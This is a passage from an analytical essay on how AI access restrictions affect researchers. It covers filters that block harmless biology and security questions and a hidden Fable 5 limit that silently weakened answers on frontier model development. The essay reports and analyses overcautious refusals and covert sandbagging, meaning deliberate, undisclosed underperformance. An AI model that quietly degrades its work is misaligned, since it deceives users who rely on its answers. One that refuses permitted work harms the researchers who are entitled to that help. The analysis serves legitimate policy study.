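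The reply is that a laboratory can avoid dependence by keeping its old methods in working order. Suppose this takes the time of 10 tasks a month. The laboratory then completes 160 tasks a month with Fable, and drops to 100 instead of 60 if it loses the model. If the loss comes after three months, the laboratory ends up 180 tasks ahead of one that never had Fable, instead of 30 behind. The precaution saves more tasks than it takes up unless access lasts more than two years.

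Some users already do this. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that the security consultant Matt Brown said overcautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in his own hardware and in other models. He used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in an internet-connected gas monitor. This takes suitable hardware and technical skill, and a small laboratory may lack both.

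Filters can even reduce dependence. If a laboratory does its 30 blocked tasks by hand, its staff stay in practice. If those tasks automatically go to another Anthropic model instead, the staff don't get that practice, and the laboratory relies on one company for all 100 tasks.

### Whether accepting weakens the pressure for a better offer

A researcher who accepts restricted access may also make a better offer less likely, because the developer may have little reason to improve a product for someone who is already paying for it.

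Example:

A developer offers a researcher partial access for one month. It then decides whether to spend 50 on fixing the filters for the following year. She pays a fee of 10 for each month of access. Net of this fee, a month is worth 100 to her without access, 170 with partial access and 200 with fixed filters.

- If she accepts at once, the developer will collect 120 in fees over the following year whether or not it fixes the filters. It therefore saves the 50, and she gets 13 × 170 = 2,210.
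- If she refuses and will go on refusing until the filters improve, the developer earns nothing from her unless it fixes them. Fixing them earns it 120 − 50 = 70, so it does. She gets 100 + 12 × 200 = 2,500.

Refusing costs her 70 in the first month but gains her 30 in each of the next twelve, which leaves her 290 better off.

This depends on her continuing to refuse, which is hard. At the end of the first month, partial access is still worth 170 to her and no access is worth 100. A developer that knows this can leave the filters as they are and wait for her to give in. She would then get 100 + 12 × 170 = 2,140, 70 less than if she had accepted at the start. Game theorists say her threat is not credible, because carrying it out would hurt her.

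Her threat becomes credible if she cannot accept the offer or has a better alternative. For example, if a competitor's model is worth 180 a month to her, she will choose it over partial access worth 170, and the developer will have to fix the filters to win her back.

In the dispute over data retention, regulated firms could not accept Anthropic's June terms without breaking their own obligations, and OpenAI offered eligible customers zero retention on its most advanced models. Willing reported that in August OpenAI also announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' data. Anthropic announced its own change within weeks. It had seen the risk from the start; according to Metz, the company had written that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

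The timing fits the bargaining argument but doesn't prove it. Bloomberg had reported in August that Anthropic was already developing the new system, so OpenAI's announcement may have changed little. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers. At least one of them, the financial technology company FIS, was already testing Anthropic's models through Project Glasswing. So customers can win better terms by complaining while they use a product, as well as by refusing it.

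Programmers accepted Fable 5 with its filters, and the filters still improved, which counts against the strong form of the argument. Anthropic reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

One reason may be how Anthropic charges for the model. The researcher in the example pays a flat fee, so the developer gains nothing when she uses the model more. A customer who pays by the amount of text the model processes earns the developer more if the filters let her do more work, even after she has accepted the first offer.

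The argument is weakest for a researcher acting alone. Suppose fixing the filters for all customers costs 5,000 in total, and each customer who holds out would be worth 120 in fees. At least 42 of them must hold out before the fix pays for itself, and each would prefer that the others hold out while she keeps partial access. Large banks can solve this problem because there are few of them and each is worth a lot to the developer, but university biologists mostly can't. An outside evaluator may have more influence than her fees suggest, since a developer may value the credibility she gives it.

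### The nonworseness claim

A separate question is whether a developer can wrong the researcher with an offer that still leaves her better off than no access would.

Philosophers have debated this mainly in discussions of exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone. A common example is a company that opens a factory in a poor country and pays very low wages. The workers choose the job because their alternatives are worse, and the company had no duty to open the factory there. Many people still think the company wrongs them.

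The nonworseness claim challenges this judgement. As *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (2022) states it, exploiting someone cannot be morally worse than not dealing with them at all, provided that the deal benefits both sides, is voluntary and has no bad effects on anyone else. The argument runs as follows:

1. The factory owner may permissibly decide not to open a factory.
2. If he does open one, he and the workers are both better off, the workers agree to the terms, and nobody else suffers.
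3. A change that benefits everyone affected, with their agreement, cannot turn a permissible situation into a wrong.
4. So opening the factory on those terms is permissible too.

Alan Wertheimer named the claim, but he treated it as a puzzle and did not accept it. He and Zwolinski discuss it further in their encyclopedia entry *Exploitation*. The claim is appealing because someone who condemns an owner for opening a low-wage factory, but accepts one who opens none, seems to prefer a world in which the workers are poorer. In *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, Barnes (2013) describes how defenders of sweatshops rely on the claim.

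*Exploitation's grounding problem* reaches a similar conclusion by considering consent. Valid consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, as when a patient agrees to surgery. The paper argues that the weaker party's consent is valid in many standard examples of exploitation, and that many of these deals are therefore not wrong.

Critics mostly attack step 3. *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* observes that philosophers generally reject the nonworseness claim if they think such deals are wrong but accept that the stronger party could have refused them. *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* argues that factory owners must pay a fair wage even though the relationship is optional. Similarly, a doctor may be free to turn away a new patient, but once she accepts him she can't defend careless treatment by saying it was better than none.

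In *Exploitation, Deontological Constraints, and Shareholder Theory*, Hughes argues that shareholder theory, the view that a company's managers should serve its shareholders, already relies on deontological constraints. These are rules that forbid some acts even when breaking them would produce better results. He concludes that people who hold this view should also accept constraints on mutually beneficial exploitation.

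For AI access, the nonworseness claim applies most directly to the terms of a deal. Suppose a developer demands a biologist's unpublished data as a condition of access. It doesn't need the data for safety, but demands them because it knows she has no comparable model to turn to. She accepts because the model is worth more to her than the data. If the nonworseness claim is right, she has no complaint, because the developer was free to sell her nothing. The critics would answer that this freedom doesn't entitle the developer to take advantage of her weak position.

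The claim also covers fewer deals than it first appears. The third condition may fail when a hospital laboratory sends patients' records to an outside company, because this can harm people who never agreed to the deal. It may also fail if one researcher's acceptance makes it harder for others to hold out for better terms.

### The all or nothing problem

A filter that blocks harmless questions gives the developer no obvious advantage over the biologist, so exploitation may be the wrong word for it. Her complaint is that the developer could have helped her more without giving up anything more. *The All or Nothing Problem* (Horton, 2017) raises a problem about rescue that fits this complaint better than exploitation does.

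In one version of the case, you can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save two children by the same sacrifice. Two judgements seem plausible:

- You may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great.
- It is wrong to save only one child, because saving both would cost you nothing more.

Together they seem to imply that if you are not going to save both children, you ought to save neither, because saving neither is permissible and saving one is wrong. But this would leave a child to die for no one's benefit.

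Horton answers that someone unwilling to make the sacrifice is permitted to save neither child, but someone willing to make it for one child must save both. In *Farewell to arms*, Edward rejects this solution and also challenges a principle that Horton thought beyond dispute and that the problem depends on.

*All or nothing but if not all next best or nothing* offers a different solution, called conditional permissions. Saving only one child is wrong, but it is permissible given that you are not going to save both. You can still be criticised for not saving both, because you could have, but it doesn't follow that you should have let both die.

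### A needless block and a risky one

In the first case, a developer could remove a block without sacrifice or risk. Withholding the model is then like doing nothing, releasing it with the block is like saving one child, and releasing it without the block is like saving both. The comparison is imperfect, because a company usually profits from a release and sacrifices nothing. Its permission to withhold the model must therefore come from its freedom to choose what to sell or from the model's dangers.

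If that permission holds, the developer acts wrongly when it releases the model with the needless block, even though the biologist is better off than she would be without the model. She can accept the model and still complain about the block. The nonworseness claim doesn't account for this because it compares the restricted offer only with no offer, and not with the better release that would have cost the same.

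Real blocks rarely fit this case exactly. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If that is right, more than half of the older version's blocks may have added no protection beyond what the newer filters provide. But the company could not have removed those blocks in September without first finding out which ones they were.

Accidental restrictions come closer to supporting the claim that restricted access can be worse than none. One user reported that OpenAI had banned him for using its Codex programming tool to study Samsung televisions. OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni later said that people should not lose accounts merely for reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works). According to IBTimes UK, he called the blocks largely accidental and said the company was fixing them. A company that knows about such an error and can easily correct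 it has little excuse for leaving it in place.

The June retention rule may also have been unnecessary for some customers. In September Anthropic gave eligible organisations zero retention on Fable before its replacement system was ready. The company either accepted more risk for a few months or judged that these customers posed little risk. If it judged the risk small, it could perhaps have offered them the same terms in June, although it would have needed time to decide who was eligible.

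Now suppose removing the block carries real risk. A thousand biologists would each gain 30 tasks a month, or 30,000 in total, but the unblocked model could also help someone cause a disaster as bad as the loss of one billion tasks. The developer should remove the block if doing so raises the monthly chance of disaster by one in 100,000, an expected harm of 10,000 tasks a month, but keep it if the increase is one in 10,000, an expected harm of 100,000.

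In the riskier case, the second judgement in Horton's problem no longer applies, because doing the greater good now carries an added risk that other people would bear. The developer does not wrong the biologist by keeping the block. Nor can the nonworseness claim be used to defend unrestricted access, since such access could harm third parties.

She may still object to how the developer divides the burden. She loses 30 tasks a month for everyone else's safety, and Anthropic now charges her for some of the refusals. The block can be justified even if the charge is not, unless the charge also deters enough misuse. The developer could reduce her loss by vetting her and lifting the block for her alone. That would cost the developer more than leaving the block in place, but it could add much less risk than lifting it for everyone.

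## Whether a hidden restriction is worse than an open one

The biologist can see when a filter blocks her question, so she can rephrase it, do the task another way or complain. At launch, Fable 5 also limited requests about building the most capable AI models without telling users. Anthropic replaced that limit within days.

### The hidden limit in Fable 5

Anthropic announced the limit in section 1.5 of the system card it published on 9 June 2026. The section dealt with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable large language models. Anthropic gave these examples:

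- building pretraining pipelines, the software that supplies data for a model's first main stage of training;
- building distributed training infrastructure, which spreads the training across many chips;
- designing machine-learning accelerators, the specialised chips that do the work.

Fable 5 would answer such a request less effectively instead of passing it to Opus 4.8, and the user would see nothing unusual. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) quoted the passage in which Anthropic named the methods it might use.

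| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Prompt modification | The text of the request, before the model processes it |
| Steering vectors | The numbers the model computes as it produces an answer, which engineers push in a chosen direction |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | A small set of parameters, through light extra training |

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the full section, in which Anthropic said it expected the model to behave almost as usual otherwise and still respond helpfully.

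Some news reports described the limit differently than Anthropic did. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Fable would default to a less capable model, which Anthropic had expressly ruled out. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* described altered prompts that produced faulty results. Anthropic had written only that it would limit the model's effectiveness, which could mean planted mistakes or a less thorough answer.

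Anthropic's main reason for having any limit was that Fable might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but that does little to stop people who are willing to break the terms. A company spokesperson later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the limit was also meant to keep Claude from helping an adversary optimise its own chips, since the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them.

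The launch post did not mention this limit. It listed only the other filters and promised that users would learn of every fallback. A researcher who read the post but not the 319-page system card could reasonably conclude that Fable 5 had no hidden limits.

### The objections and the reversal

Researchers found the passage within hours. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton University, told the Wall Street Journal that the "uniform disdain" for this safeguard was among the first reactions of its kind to an AI company's guardrail. Mint republished the Journal's report.

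Much of the anger was about the secrecy. Lambert, the open-model researcher who wanted a scheme for vetted academics, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier and an open downgrade, as it had for biology. Willison disliked having a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Gizmodo quoted a Reddit user who would have accepted a refusal but compared the hidden limit to taking a customer's money and poisoning his code.

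Other critics objected to the restriction itself and would have objected even if it had been open. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had the safety case backwards because, as the leading laboratory, it would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. The frontier would still advance, and Anthropic's lead would grow. Howard proposed the opposite rule, under which the laboratory with the top model may not use it for frontier work but everyone else may. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that the policy strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

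Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Anthropic backed down and apologised late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch. Anthropic said that, starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as biology and cybersecurity requests already did. The government's order took Fable 5 offline on 12 June, so the hidden limit was active for little more than three days at most.

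The reversal resolved the objection to secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but said the change did not fully restore his trust. It also did not address Howard's objection, because Anthropic could still use the model for work that it blocked for others.

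### Why a hidden limit can be narrower

In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it made its original choice because it wanted to release Fable quickly and safely. "Visible safeguards can be probed", it wrote, so they have to be robust, and making them robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, it said, which allowed the company to ship quickly "with very few false positives".

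The argument can be set out in steps:

1. An open block tells the sender that the filter has flagged this request.
2. Someone who wants forbidden help can compare the requests that the filter blocks with those it allows, and so learn where its boundary lies.
3. To hold up against such people, an open filter needs a wide safety margin.
4. A slightly worse answer gives a much weaker signal, because the sender can't easily tell it from an ordinary bad answer.
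5. The developer can therefore leave out most of the margin, and fewer harmless users lose anything.

On this account, the hidden limit took the least away from ordinary researchers. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* severely criticises the decision but accepts that this was the real reasoning. It also accepts that, judged only by the answers users received, the hidden limit was better for them than any other option that met Anthropic's requirements.

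Later events support the third step. When Anthropic made the limit visible, it warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In its *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, Anthropic admits that it put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and promises to improve precision later.

The argument about speed is weaker. Anthropic announced the replacement about a day after launch, so starting with a broad open limit would probably have delayed the release by a few days at most. The main benefit of the hidden limit was fewer false positives.

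*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* also raises the question of why, if hidden limits are harder to defeat, Anthropic did not use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where misuse seems more dangerous. One possible answer is that far more harmless users ask about biology and security, so a hidden limit there would spoil many more honest projects. If so, hidden limits are justified only where harmless requests near the boundary are rare.

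Readers of that essay also disagreed about how well the limit would work against a government or a large company. One thought that such an adversary would soon learn to recognise a weakened answer and treat it as a refusal. Another replied that this is hard for someone who has never seen the model's full-strength work in the same field. Neither had evidence to support their view, and three days of use had produced little.

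### Comparing open and hidden limits per task

The trade-off between a narrow hidden limit and a wide open one is easier to judge with numbers. The table keeps the values of the researcher's tasks from the 100-task example and adds two for a hidden limit:

| What happens | Value |
|---|---|
| She does the task with her baseline tools | 1 |
| The frontier model answers at full strength | 2 |
| The model gives a silently weakened answer and she relies on it | −3 |
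| She checks an answer before relying on it | 0.5 less |

The weakened answer is worse than no answer because she builds on it. For example, a flaw in a training program may show up only after weeks of computing, so she loses the computing time as well as the answer.

Let q be the share of her tasks that the limit affects.

- **Open limit.** She sees each block and does that task with her baseline tools. Her average is 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q.
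- **Hidden limit, and she trusts the model.** Her average is 2(1 − q) − 3q = 2 − 5q.
- **Hidden limit, and she checks every answer.** Suppose her checks catch every weakened answer and she redoes those tasks with her baseline tools. Her average is 2 − q − 0.5 = 1.5 − q.

| Share of tasks affected | Open | Hidden and trusted | Hidden and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.98 | 1.90 | 1.48 |
| 5% | 1.95 | 1.75 | 1.45 |
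| 15% | 1.85 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| 30% | 1.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

In every row, the open limit is best for her. Anthropic's point is that the two kinds of limit would affect different shares of her tasks, so they belong in different rows. If she trusts the model, access with a hidden limit on 2% of her tasks is worth 1.90. That is more than access with an open limit on 15% (1.85), but less than with an open limit on 5% (1.95). With these values, a trusting researcher is better off with the hidden limit only if the open one would affect more than five times as many tasks.

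The argument for hiding the restriction depends on how the share of traffic affected by the hidden limit compares with the share affected by the open one, which nobody outside Anthropic knows. The company estimated the hidden limit's share at 0.03%, but gave no matching figure for the open limit in its statements about the reversal.

Which limit is better also depends on how bad the weakened answers were. If they were as good as her baseline tools, each would be worth 1, and a hidden limit at 2% would be worth 1.98, more than the open limit at 5%. The two limits are equal when a weakened answer is worth −0.5, and the open limit is better when it is worth less than that.

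The revised system card offers a little evidence on this. Early prototypes of the hidden limit caused the model's reasoning to fail repeatedly, which Anthropic noticed partly because the model showed signs of distress. The launched version did not increase those signs. This suggests that it does not share the prototypes' fault, but a model can give a poor answer without showing any sign of distress.

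Now suppose that checking is harder. To test advice on a large training run, a researcher may have to do much of the work again, so let a check cost 1 instead of 0.5. At a rate of 30%, her options are:

- trust every answer, for an average of 0.5;
- check every answer, for an average of 0.7;
- stop using the model, for an average of 1.

If she knows about the limit and its rate, her best choice is to stop relying on the frontier model, which is then worth nothing to her. If she doesn't know, she keeps trusting it and gets 0.5, half of what she would have had with no access. An open limit at the same 30% rate would have given her 1.70. Good's theorem doesn't rule out this loss, because it assumes that she knows how reliable her source is.

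### How 0.03% of traffic can be 30% of one group's

A rate of 30% may seem far from Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%, but the two figures can describe the same limit.

Example:

Suppose users send a model one million requests and the hidden limit affects 0.03% of them, or 300. If all 300 come from a group of researchers who sent 1,000 requests between them, the limit affects 30% of that group's requests and none of anyone else's.

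In this example the group sends 0.1% of all requests. Anthropic's other figure, that fewer than 0.1% of organisations were affected, doesn't establish the group's actual share of requests, because organisations differ greatly in how much they use a model. The limit would affect about 1% of the group's requests if they were heavy users who sent 3% of all traffic, but 60% if they sent only 0.05%.

An average over all traffic mostly describes people who never come near the limit. A researcher deciding whether to trust Fable needs the rate for work like her own, which she couldn't calculate from Anthropic's announcement.

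She also could not be sure whether she belonged to the group. Safety researchers also train models, and some study how training data affects a model's later behaviour, which is close to "building pretraining pipelines". *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that much safety work lies near this boundary, and that Anthropic's filters had blocked harmless requests before. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their research. Anthropic's stated target was narrower, but he could not have tested whether the filter kept to it.

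### Knowing that a limit exists and knowing when it acts

A developer can be open about a restriction in two ways. General disclosure means telling users that the limit exists. Notice means telling a user each time the limit affects one of her requests. Anthropic gave general disclosure of the Fable 5 limit in the system card but deliberately withheld notice.

| Arrangement | What the user knows | What she can do |
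|---|---|---|
| No disclosure and no notice | Nothing | Blame herself, or the model, for a bad result |
| Disclosure without notice | Some answers may be deliberately weak | Check every answer, avoid the model, or take the risk |
| Disclosure with notice | This answer comes from a weaker model, or the system has refused | Use other tools for this task and trust the rest |

Telling users that a restriction exists, but not when it applies, is fairer than complete secrecy because it gives affected users a chance to protect themselves. But unlike complete secrecy, it also worries users whom the restriction never affects.

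In an online discussion, a researcher who worked on unusual model designs said that Fable had openly refused some requests. The researcher then feared that it might be silently sabotaging the ones it did answer, and stopped using it for that kind of work. After others in the discussion reported no trouble, the researcher decided to try again. There is no evidence that Fable weakened any of its answers, but while the researcher avoided it, they were no better off for that work than if they had no access.

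Others shared this worry. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that within a day of the announcement, almost none of the author's friends in safety research could tell whether their work would trigger the limit, and that they were extremely hesitant to use Fable. This evidence comes from one circle of friends rather than a survey, but their reasoning fits the calculation. Someone who can't estimate q, and for whom a bad answer would have serious consequences, may sensibly avoid the model.

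*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* makes the same point about users in general. It argues that an open limit which acts ten times as often, on 0.3% of requests, would do less damage than a hidden one that acts on 0.03% but makes people suspicious of 3%. With the values used above, the figures for 10,000 tasks are:

| Source of loss | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden limit on 0.03% of tasks, if everyone trusts the model | 3 × 5 | 15 |
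| Open limit on 0.3% of tasks | 30 × 1 | 30 |
| Checks on 3% of tasks out of suspicion | 300 × 0.5 | 150 |

The hidden limit does less harm than an open one only while almost everyone trusts the model. That advantage disappears once suspicious users make about 30 needless checks in 10,000 tasks. Anthropic could have avoided the suspicion by not mentioning the limit in the system card, but then a leak or a careful experiment might have revealed it, and users would have had more reason to doubt everything else.

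Telling users about a restriction also helps the developer correct mistakes. On the Wednesday after launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade for Understanding AI's writer, who got a normal answer the next day. It isn't clear that complaints caused the change. But users can report an absurd block only if they know it happened, and they can't tell that from a slightly worse answer. For the same reason, a developer could widen a hidden limit over time, and outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a general decline in quality.

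After the reversal, one user saw Fable switch to Opus 4.8 while he was analysing possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. He said the work was good and that he would not have known about the switch without the notice. In his case, a silent switch might have done little harm. If the mathematics had been harder, though, he would have wanted to know which model had checked it.

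The drawback of giving notice of a restriction, as Anthropic noted, is that it tells everyone where the limit is, including the people it is meant to stop. Whether notice should be required, and with what exceptions, is a policy question.

### Benchmarks

Benchmark scores tell researchers how far to trust a model, and a limit that acts on some test questions changes what the score measures. With an open limit, testers can see the effect and correct for it. The company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reported two results, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*:

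- When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, the score was 93.18%, the second best of any model.
- When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the score was 55.56%, in 94th place.

A reader who has both figures can see what happened, though neither is the "true" ability of Fable 5. Similarly, Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks with checkable results, reports a pass rate of 22.8% for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for those in which a safeguard brought in Opus 4.8.

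With a hidden limit, testers couldn't make either comparison.

Example:

If a hidden limit lowers a model's success rate from 90% to 50% on a quarter of the tasks in a test, the model scores (0.75 × 90) + (0.25 × 50) = 80% overall. A tester who sees only that score can't distinguish this model from one that solves 80% of tasks with no hidden limit.

A hidden restriction can make a model's test score misleading in either direction. If the test includes many affected tasks, the score understates what the model can do for people in other fields. With no affected tasks, it overstates what a researcher in the affected field will get. A hidden limit on AI development would have weakened the model on the tasks that outsiders use to judge whether it can speed up AI research, so a low score might have reflected only the limit. Mint reported at the time that AI researchers had raised this concern.

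A permanent weakness, such as the limit on AI-research skills that Anthropic trained into version 5.2, causes less trouble than a limit that switches on and off. If the model is poor at a skill in every setting, a researcher can test that skill and rely on the result. An intermittent limit may not show up in her test but still affect her project.

### Replication

Studies that use commercial models are already difficult to replicate, because answers vary by chance and providers update the models. An open filter adds another source of change. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, so a score for Fable 5 with its safeguards on may change. In one small example, the protein question produced a downgrade one day and a normal answer the next.

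A filter may also respond to more than the question itself. The immunologist Unutmaz told the Wall Street Journal that Fable refused even when he wrote "hello", and he suspected the biology in his chat history was the reason. If he was right, two scientists could send the same words and get answers from different models.

When a limit is open, each laboratory can record which model produced each answer and leave out the affected ones. When it is hidden, researchers don't know they need to do this. Suppose one laboratory reports that a model designed a good training method, and a second can't reproduce the result. The first result may have been luck, the second laboratory may have made a mistake, or the limit may have affected only one of them. Repeating the experiment more times would help rule out luck, but it would not reveal the limit if it acted on the second laboratory every time.

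Anyone who used Fable 5 for machine-learning research between 9 and 12 June has no marker in their records to separate affected answers from normal ones. Anthropic also rewrote section 1.5 of the system card on 11 June and noted the change in a changelog. The current card describes only the open fallback, and the original wording survives in quotations by people such as Willison.

### Whether the hidden limit deceived users

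Another objection to hidden limits, besides harm to research, is that they deceive people, which could be wrong even when nobody suffers a loss. Deceiving someone means, roughly, deliberately causing her to believe something false. A person who asks Fable for help and gets a fluent answer will normally assume that it is trying to help her. Under the hidden limit, that assumption was false for some requests, and the limit worked only as long as she could not tell which.

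Anthropic's own standards make the charge more serious. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be helpful while avoiding deceptive actions. Forethought, a research organisation, quotes a more specific passage in *Notes on Inference Integrity*, which asks Claude to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is failing to, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (deliberately performing below its ability). Anthropic had trained the model to be open about holding back, then added a system that made it hold back in secret. Forethought argues that this hidden limit plausibly went against the commitment in the constitution.

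Safety researchers have long worried about an AI that pretends to help while pursuing its own aims. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* compares that fear with the Fable limit. Fable's developer, not the model, decided to hold back, but a user who receives the weakened work would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the company announced the limit, so anyone who read the system card knew about it. They add that most of the people it was aimed at were breaking their contract, which weakened their claim to good service. They also argue that every AI company shapes its models' answers in ways users can't see, for example by training them to avoid violent or sexual content, as noted in the *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* system card.

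The first reply works only for people who knew about the restriction, and the launch post gave others the wrong impression. The second justifies refusing service to rule-breakers, but it less clearly justifies giving them bad work that looks good. It also doesn't address the case of a researcher whom the classifier flagged by mistake. The third is partly right, since a developer could not tell users about every influence on an answer. But training a model to avoid violent scenes does not usually lead a user to rely on a flawed result, whereas the Fable limit covered technical work, in which the user would act on the answer.

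Forethought is more concerned that a company which has built these methods for a defensible purpose could also use them for others. It could make an honest model less honest on one sensitive topic, or make an impartial model favour one government, and could do this for a single person or political party. Such a change would be quick to introduce and remove, and much harder to discover than a change in training. Governments might also press companies to make such changes. None of this happened with Fable 5, and Anthropic disclosed what it did do.

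### Publicity and the comparison with fraud detection

Philosophers have also asked whether a government policy can be just if it works only in secret. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose or provoke everyone's resistance. By this test, it is unjust to borrow money with no intention of repaying it, because nobody would lend to a person who announced that intention.

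How Fable 5 fares under Kant's test depends on whether Anthropic would have to announce its general principle or each use of it. Announcing each use ("we have weakened this answer") would have defeated the purpose. But Kant's test is about principles, and Anthropic did announce that it would weaken some answers without notice, and expected the limit to go on working. The principle therefore passes the first part of the test. The second part does not favour Anthropic, because the principle provoked so much resistance once it became widely known that the company withdrew it in about a day.

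Kant added that passing the test does not prove that a principle is just, because a party with overwhelming power does not need to hide its intentions. A developer whose model is far better than any other might announce an unfair limit and still keep its customers.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that people should choose the basic principles of their society on the understanding that everyone will know them. When the rules are public, people know what to expect from institutions and from each other, and can plan accordingly. Rawls was writing about the basic structure of a society, so his condition applies to a software product like Fable only by analogy. By that analogy, disclosing a restriction in general terms is not enough when the rule is vague. The safety researchers who could not tell whether their work counted as "frontier LLM development" knew there was a rule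 but could not plan around it.

The best reply to both philosophers comes from fraud detection. A bank tells its customers that it may stop suspicious payments, but doesn't tell them which amounts, places or patterns make a payment suspicious. If it did, thieves would adjust their payments to avoid detection. Most customers accept this secrecy because it protects their money, and few people would call the bank dishonest.

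This is a good defence of keeping triggers secret, and Anthropic can use it for all of its classifiers. It does not justify hiding the limit itself, because a customer normally finds out when the bank stops her payment, and she can then call, prove who she is and have the payment released. The case would be closer to Fable's if the bank confirmed the payment but quietly sent less than the full amount.

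Many countries require banks to report suspected money laundering and forbid them to warn the customer. This secrecy is reasonable because a warning would let a criminal move the money. But a legislature made the rule, a public authority receives the report, and the bank does not falsify the customer's balance in the meantime. Anthropic set its own rule, the people it restricted included its competitors, and no outside body could check which answers it had weakened. The open fallback that replaced the hidden limit is much closer to ordinary fraud detection, because Anthropic still keeps the details of its triggers to itself but the researcher can see when one takes effect.

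## What restrictions cost researchers and what they prevent

When a filter blocks requests openly, users can count the blocks and describe the work they lost. Most of the published counts for Fable still come from Anthropic, which also sets the filters and chooses what to compare. Outsiders have added a small test and a lot of testimony. It is harder to measure what the filters prevent, because nobody can count attacks that didn't happen.

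### What "less than 5% of sessions" means for a specialist

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. An average over all users can be accurate even if the filters block nearly every request from one profession.

Example:

Suppose biologists account for 2% of all sessions, and the filters interrupt all of their sessions and 2% of everyone else's. The filters would then interrupt just under 4% of sessions overall (2% + 98% × 2%). The launch figure would be correct even though every biologist ended up with the weaker model.

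Researchers who give the model long jobs will also run into the filters more often than people who ask single questions, even when their topics are equally harmless. If each request has a 1% chance of triggering a filter, independently of the others, a session with 100 requests has a 63% chance of being interrupted.

An independent tester tried to measure the difference between subjects by giving Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard set of academic multiple-choice questions.

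| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| All eight subjects | 43 of 120 (36%) |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The test is too small to show that Fable 5's filter was stricter on school biology than on virology, because the two differ by only four questions, but the gap between biology and mathematics is much too large to be chance. The results fit the filters Fable 5 had at launch better than those it has had since August.

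### Why most flagged requests are harmless

A classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it flags something.

Example:

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and flags 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests:

- 1 is harmful, and the classifier almost certainly flags it;
- 9,999 are harmless, and the classifier flags about 200 of them.

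About 200 of every 201 flags are false, although the classifier judges 98% of all requests correctly.

This happens because harmful requests are so rare. Catching the last 1% of them would barely change the ratio of false flags to true ones. Cutting the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags from 2% to 0.3% would still leave 30 false flags for each true one. The ratio is lower among users who send harmful requests more often. In a group where 1 request in 100 is harmful, the classifier with the 2% rate would produce 198 false flags and 99 true ones in every 10,000 requests, or two false flags for each true one.

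A filter can be worth having even when a high share of its flags are false. In the 100-task example, each harmless request sent to the fallback loses the value of one baseline task, so 200 false flags lose the value of 200 tasks. The filter is worth having if stopping one harmful request prevents enough harm to outweigh that loss. This is easy to believe when the request could help someone make a biological weapon, even if the person would probably fail, but harder when it could help with a minor nuisance.

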